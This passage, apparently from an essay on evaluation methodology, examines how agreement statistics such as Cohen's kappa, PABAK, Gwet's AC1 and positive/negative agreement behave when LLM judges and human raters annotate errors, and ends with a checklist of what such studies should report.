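If Llama never marked an answer "yes", then OLMo must have marked 2.42% of the answers "yes" and Qwen 3.78%, because those are the rates at which they disagreed with Llama. OLMo and Qwen disagreed on 3.76% of the answers, so both would have marked 1.22% "yes". These shares give a kappa of 0.375, exactly the published value, so Llama must have marked almost no answers "yes".

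Liu and colleagues interpret the low kappas as disagreement between the models about which answers deserve a "yes". That is fair for OLMo and Qwen, since when one assigned a "yes", the other did so only 39% of the time on average. But the two kappas of zero arose because Llama hardly ever used that label.

The sampling design can also help a reader work out counts that a paper doesn't report. Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, had an expert check an LLM's labels for seven kinds of drug in child welfare records. For inhalants, the sample had 100 records that the model had flagged and 200 that it hadn't. The expert accepted 35 of the flags. If the model missed no cases among the other 200, kappa is 0.42, which matches the published figure. The model and the expert therefore both flagged 35 records, the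 model alone flagged 65, and neither flagged the remaining 200.

With both tables, a reader can calculate the same measure for each study and compare the two on detection or on classification. If a list combined "no error" with several error types, merging the types gives a table for detection, and keeping only the outputs that both raters flagged gives a table for classification. If prevalence still differs a lot, the model of raters with fixed accuracy gives a rough idea of how much of the gap between the figures that difference could explain.

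If a reader can't recover the tables, I don't think there is a good way to rank the studies. It is better to quote each figure with a description of the task.

### 87.5% beside 94%

A paper from October 2026 shows how easily figures that measure different things can look comparable. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) trained a controller called ARIA to decide when a cheap model should consult a stronger one. To study the remaining failures, they had an LLM judge apply MAST, Cemri and colleagues' list of 14 failure modes, to more than 1,600 failed runs. A human check of 40 runs agreed with the judge's primary failure mode on 35 (87.5%).

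Sowietzki and colleagues cite, "for context", the LLM annotator that Cemri and colleagues built for MAST, which had 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 against expert labels. A reader could easily conclude that the newer judge is slightly worse.

Cemri and colleagues also published the annotator's recall (0.77) and precision (0.833). Together with its accuracy of 94%, these are enough to recover its table. Let p be the share of decisions on which the experts answered "yes". The annotator found 0.77p and missed 0.23p. With a precision of 0.833, it answered "yes" on 0.77p / 0.833 = 0.924p of all decisions, so it wrongly answered "yes" on 0.924p − 0.77p = 0.154p. Its errors total 0.23p + 0.154p = 0.384p. They also make up 6% of all decisions, so p is about 0.156.

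| Per 1,000 decisions | Annotator: yes | Annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: yes | 120 | 36 |
| Experts: no | 24 | 820 |

Kappa for this table is 0.765, which matches the published 0.77. Cemri and colleagues also tested the annotator without worked examples and got an accuracy of 0.89, a recall of 0.62 and a precision of 0.68. Those figures imply that the experts said "yes" 16% of the time and that kappa was 0.58, which also matches the published value.

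A "yes" rate of about 16% fits pooled yes-or-no decisions about 14 modes, because it means just over two modes per run. A question about whole runs should give a higher rate, since the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. A choice of one mode per run would give a rate of only one in 14, or about 7%. It would also make precision equal recall, because every wrong choice would add one false "yes" and one missed mode.

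The two percentages therefore describe different tasks.

| | Sowietzki and colleagues | Cemri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which mode is primary? | Is this mode present? |
| Possible answers | 14 | 2 |
| One decision covers | A failed run | One mode on one run |
| Agreement | 87.5% | 94% |
| Agreement from always saying "no" | Doesn't apply | 84% |

Converting each figure to the other's format shows how much the format matters. If each primary label becomes 14 yes-or-no answers, a wrong choice produces two mistakes and 12 matches. Five wrong choices in 40 runs then become ten mistakes in 560 decisions, which raises agreement from 87.5% to 98.2%. Conversely, 94% accuracy on the 14 yes-or-no answers means 0.84 mistakes per run on average. If mistakes on different modes are unrelated, the annotator gets all 14 modes right on 42% of runs.

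Neither conversion makes the comparison fair, because the two tasks require different decisions. A judge that names one mode must choose which matters most but can ignore the rest, while an annotator that marks every mode must check for each one but doesn't have to rank them.

Kappa doesn't resolve the comparison either, because calculating it requires the table of primary labels, which Sowietzki and colleagues don't publish. If the human and the judge used all 14 modes equally often, kappa would be 0.87. If a few common modes raised chance agreement to 50%, it would be 0.75. The published 0.77 lies between these values, so we can't tell which kappa is higher. The sample is also small, and a 95% confidence interval for agreement in 35 out of 40 cases is about 74% to 95%.

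Where the five disagreements fell matters more than the gap between 87.5% and 94%. The human and the judge agreed on all ten runs in which the cheap model worked alone and all ten in which it consulted at every opportunity, but on only seven of the ten runs with ARIA, whose failures are the most important ones for the paper to explain.

A fair comparison would take little extra work. The judge already marks every mode that occurs in a run, as well as the primary one. If a person did the same for the 40 runs, there would be 560 decisions to compare with those of Cemri and colleagues' annotator.

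### Alternatives to kappa on one lopsided table

Many researchers report a coefficient other than kappa when one answer is much more common than the other. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and uses raw agreement and two of the alternatives below. The choice of measure can completely change how well the raters in a study appear to agree.

In Çetin and Danış's study, the senior physician judged ten catheters unjustified. Another physician judged one of those ten unjustified and no others. If "unjustified" counts as "yes", both physicians said "yes" once (a = 1), the senior physician alone said "yes" nine times (b + c = 9), and both said "no" 107 times (d = 107).

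| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (a + d) / total | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | Chance based on each rater's own rates | 0.17 |
| PABAK | 2 × raw agreement − 1 | 0.85 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (raw agreement − C) / (1 − C), where C = 2p(1 − p) | 0.92 |
| Agreement on positives | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0.18 |
| Agreement on negatives | 2d / (2d + b + c) | 0.96 |
| Estimated rater accuracy | Accuracy at which the model gives the same kappa | 86% |

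In the formula for AC1, p is the average share of "yes" answers, here 4.7%.

Vanbelle and colleagues explain that prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is the kappa that results if chance agreement is defined as how often two fair coin tosses would match. For a yes-or-no question, that is always 50%, so PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape* warns that PABAK ignores differences in prevalence and assumes that raters use the labels equally often.

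Adding unflagged records to a sample can raise PABAK even when the model's flags are no more accurate. In Perron and colleagues' inhalant category, PABAK was 0.57, although 65 of the model's 100 flags were wrong. If the sample had included 9,900 unflagged records instead of 200, again with no missed cases, PABAK would have been 0.99. Kappa would have risen from 0.42 to 0.52, and agreement on positives would have stayed at 0.52.

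AC1 changes the chance term in a different way. For K categories, it multiplies each category's share of the answers by one minus that share, adds the products, and divides the total by K − 1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that the result can never exceed 0.5. With two categories, it is largest when the answers are evenly split and shrinks as one answer becomes more dominant. Kappa's chance term grows as that happens, so the two coefficients differ most when one answer dominates the sample.

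*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that kappa gives raters no credit for recognising that most cases belong to one class, which is a reasonable argument for AC1. But AC1 can give the same credit to raters who answer at random. Two raters who each say "yes" to a random 5% of outputs agree on 90.5% of them. Their kappa is 0 and their agreement on positives is 5%, but their PABAK is 0.81 and their AC1 is 0.90.

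This is a particular problem when every item in a sample has the same label. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports raw agreement and AC1 for a set of papers chosen to all focus on race, since kappa was undefined for that set. A high AC1 there can't show that the two models doing the labelling would correctly label a paper on another subject. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, AC1 and kappa values are also not comparable, and Landis and Koch's verbal labels don't apply to AC1.

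Agreement is easier to interpret when it is reported separately for positives and negatives. Agreement on positives equals F1. Raw agreement is the average of the positive and negative figures, weighted by how often the raters use each answer. In the catheter table, 95% of the weight falls on "no", so raw agreement is 92% even though agreement is only 18% on the cases an audit is meant to find. Both figures are necessary because agreement may be low on either answer. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example with 94% agreement on "yes" and 22% on "no".

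These two figures aren't corrected for chance. Raters who say "yes" at random to 80% of outputs will have 80% agreement on positives. Kappa does correct for chance, so it should appear beside them.

A separate kappa for each category can show where raters agree poorly, but it adds nothing when there are only two possible answers and is unstable for rare categories. On the catheter checklist, one physician ticked "neurogenic bladder" for 44 patients, the senior physician for six and the third for none. Kappa for all three physicians was −0.026 for that item and −0.003 for wound care, which almost nobody ticked. AC1 separated the two items clearly (0.668 and 0.994), but the counts of 44, six and zero show the disagreement more directly.

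Estimating the raters' accuracy requires the strongest assumptions. An accuracy of 86% would reproduce the catheter kappa, but the model then predicts that each physician would call about 20 catheters unjustified, when one actually called one unjustified and the other called ten. Fitting the model to raw agreement instead gives an accuracy of 96%. When the two estimates differ this much, the model doesn't describe the raters well enough to use.

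For a yes-or-no question, the most useful combination to report is the four counts, kappa, and agreement on positives and on negatives. AC1 is a reasonable addition if those figures are also reported. PABAK can be left out, since readers can calculate it by doubling the raw agreement and subtracting one.

### Human agreement as a reference for LLM judges

Researchers often defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This is a good argument if the people and the judge answered the same question about the same outputs, with the same options and information.

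In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether model responses broke a given rule, with two people rating each of 90 responses. Kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between the automated judge and people. The paper concludes that the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. That may well be right, but with 90 responses, the 95% interval around 0.76 is roughly 0.62 to 0.90, so a moderately worse judge could have produced the same result.

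A study should also compare the judge with individual people, not only with their consensus. Suppose three people and a judge are each 90% accurate on a sample in which half of the outputs contain an error, and they make their mistakes independently. The kappa between any two of them is 0.64. A majority vote of the three people is right 97% of the time, so the judge's kappa with the majority is 0.76. Comparing 0.76 with the 0.64 between two people would make the judge seem better than a person, even though they are equally accurate.

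*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56. These figures are not directly comparable to a kappa between two individual people, because they measure agreement with a consensus. Kappa on single criteria varied more widely, from 0.34 to 1.00.

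*Tiny Moves* (2026) had two people flag errors using the judge's exact prompt, without seeing the judge's labels or each other's. It measures the judge's agreement with each person as well as with their consensus, which allows a fair comparison.

People who helped write the reference labels are a poor source for the human agreement figure, because they already know how the team settled the hard cases. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two new annotators label a small sample with the same instructions as the LLM, and used their errors to estimate how ambiguous the task was. Xu and colleagues argue that pushing a model's agreement above the limit set by ambiguity risks teaching it the quirks of particular annotators.

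The idea is sound, but the formula for dividing up a model's errors is crude because it uses only the error rates of the people and the model. If each is wrong on 10% of items, the formula attributes half of the model's errors to the task, even if the people found all the items the model got wrong easy and made their own mistakes on other items.

Another approach is to test whether an LLM judge could replace one of the human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out each person in turn and compares both that person's ratings and the LLM's with those of the remaining people. The LLM passes if, after allowing for its lower cost, it does significantly better than at least half of the people.

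In *LEXam* (2025), three experts graded 50 answers to law exam questions, and their average weighted kappa was only 0.49. A judge made of several LLMs still beat all three experts on the replacement test, with no allowance for cost. This is good evidence that the judge's grades are close to the experts'. But part of its advantage may come from averaging across LLMs, which smooths out erratic grades, whereas a single expert's grades are not averaged.

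Agreement between human raters is a weak benchmark if the raters share a mistake or are careless, as many of the crowd workers who checked hotel summaries were.

If researchers know the true labels, they can measure accuracy directly. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that agreement coefficients measure the wrong thing in that case, and recommends the average of sensitivity and specificity, which doesn't depend on prevalence. Cemri and colleagues' annotator would score 0.87 on this measure if the expert labels are treated as true. If only 1% of decisions were positive, the same annotator would still score 0.87, but about four out of five of its "yes" answers would be wrong. Users therefore also need to know how common the errors are.

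### Why a threshold such as 0.60 misleads

Liu and colleagues cite a kappa of at least 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement between human annotators, and find that none of their pairs of LLM judges reaches it. Their main advice, to use several judges and publish the agreement between them, is sensible. The threshold adds little, because pairs of judges can fall below it for very different reasons. For example, Llama and OLMo had a kappa of 0.000 both on whether an answer suggested tests or a specialist, where they agreed 98% of the time, and on whether it suggested managing symptoms at home, where they agreed 31% of the time.

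Because kappa depends on prevalence, two raters who are each 90% accurate would pass the kappa threshold if half of the outputs contained an error and fail it if only a tenth did. With a pooled kappa, even raters who never look at the outputs can pass.

A kappa threshold of 0.60 can reject an LLM judge for disagreeing about cases on which experts also disagree. The experts in LEXam would fall below it too. The threshold can also accept a judge with a kappa of 0.65 on a task where people reach 0.90, although the judge disagrees with people far more than they disagree with each other. For this reason, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a human kappa of 0.801 as its baseline. It also compares each LLM with each person separately. Its baseline is a better standard than 0.60 for its own task, but would be just as arbitrary for another.

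An acceptable level of agreement depends on what the labels are for. A team removing dangerous outputs mostly needs to know how many the judge misses, while a team ranking failure modes by frequency needs to know whether another rater would produce the same ranking. Good pooled agreement doesn't guarantee the same ranking, as the catheter audit shows.

### What a study should report

Sample size deserves more attention than it usually gets. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate that if about a third of the items are positive, three raters need 144 items to estimate an agreement of 80% to within plus or minus five percentage points. They also warn that common software often calculates uncertainty as if the true kappa were zero, which tends to make the confidence intervals too narrow.

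A study of error annotation should report:

- how the researchers chose the outputs, and what share contained an error, overall and by type
- the exact question and options, including any "no error", "other" or "unsure" answer, and what counted as a match
- the number of outputs and raters, and whether the raters saw a reference answer, a model's suggestions or one another's labels
- the full agreement table from before any discussion, with a separate table for each error type in multi-label annotation
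- kappa for detection and for classification separately, with the version used and the outputs each one covers
- agreement on positives and on negatives for every yes-or-no question
- confidence intervals that treat all decisions about one output as related
- for an LLM judge, its agreement with each person and the agreement between people on the same outputs
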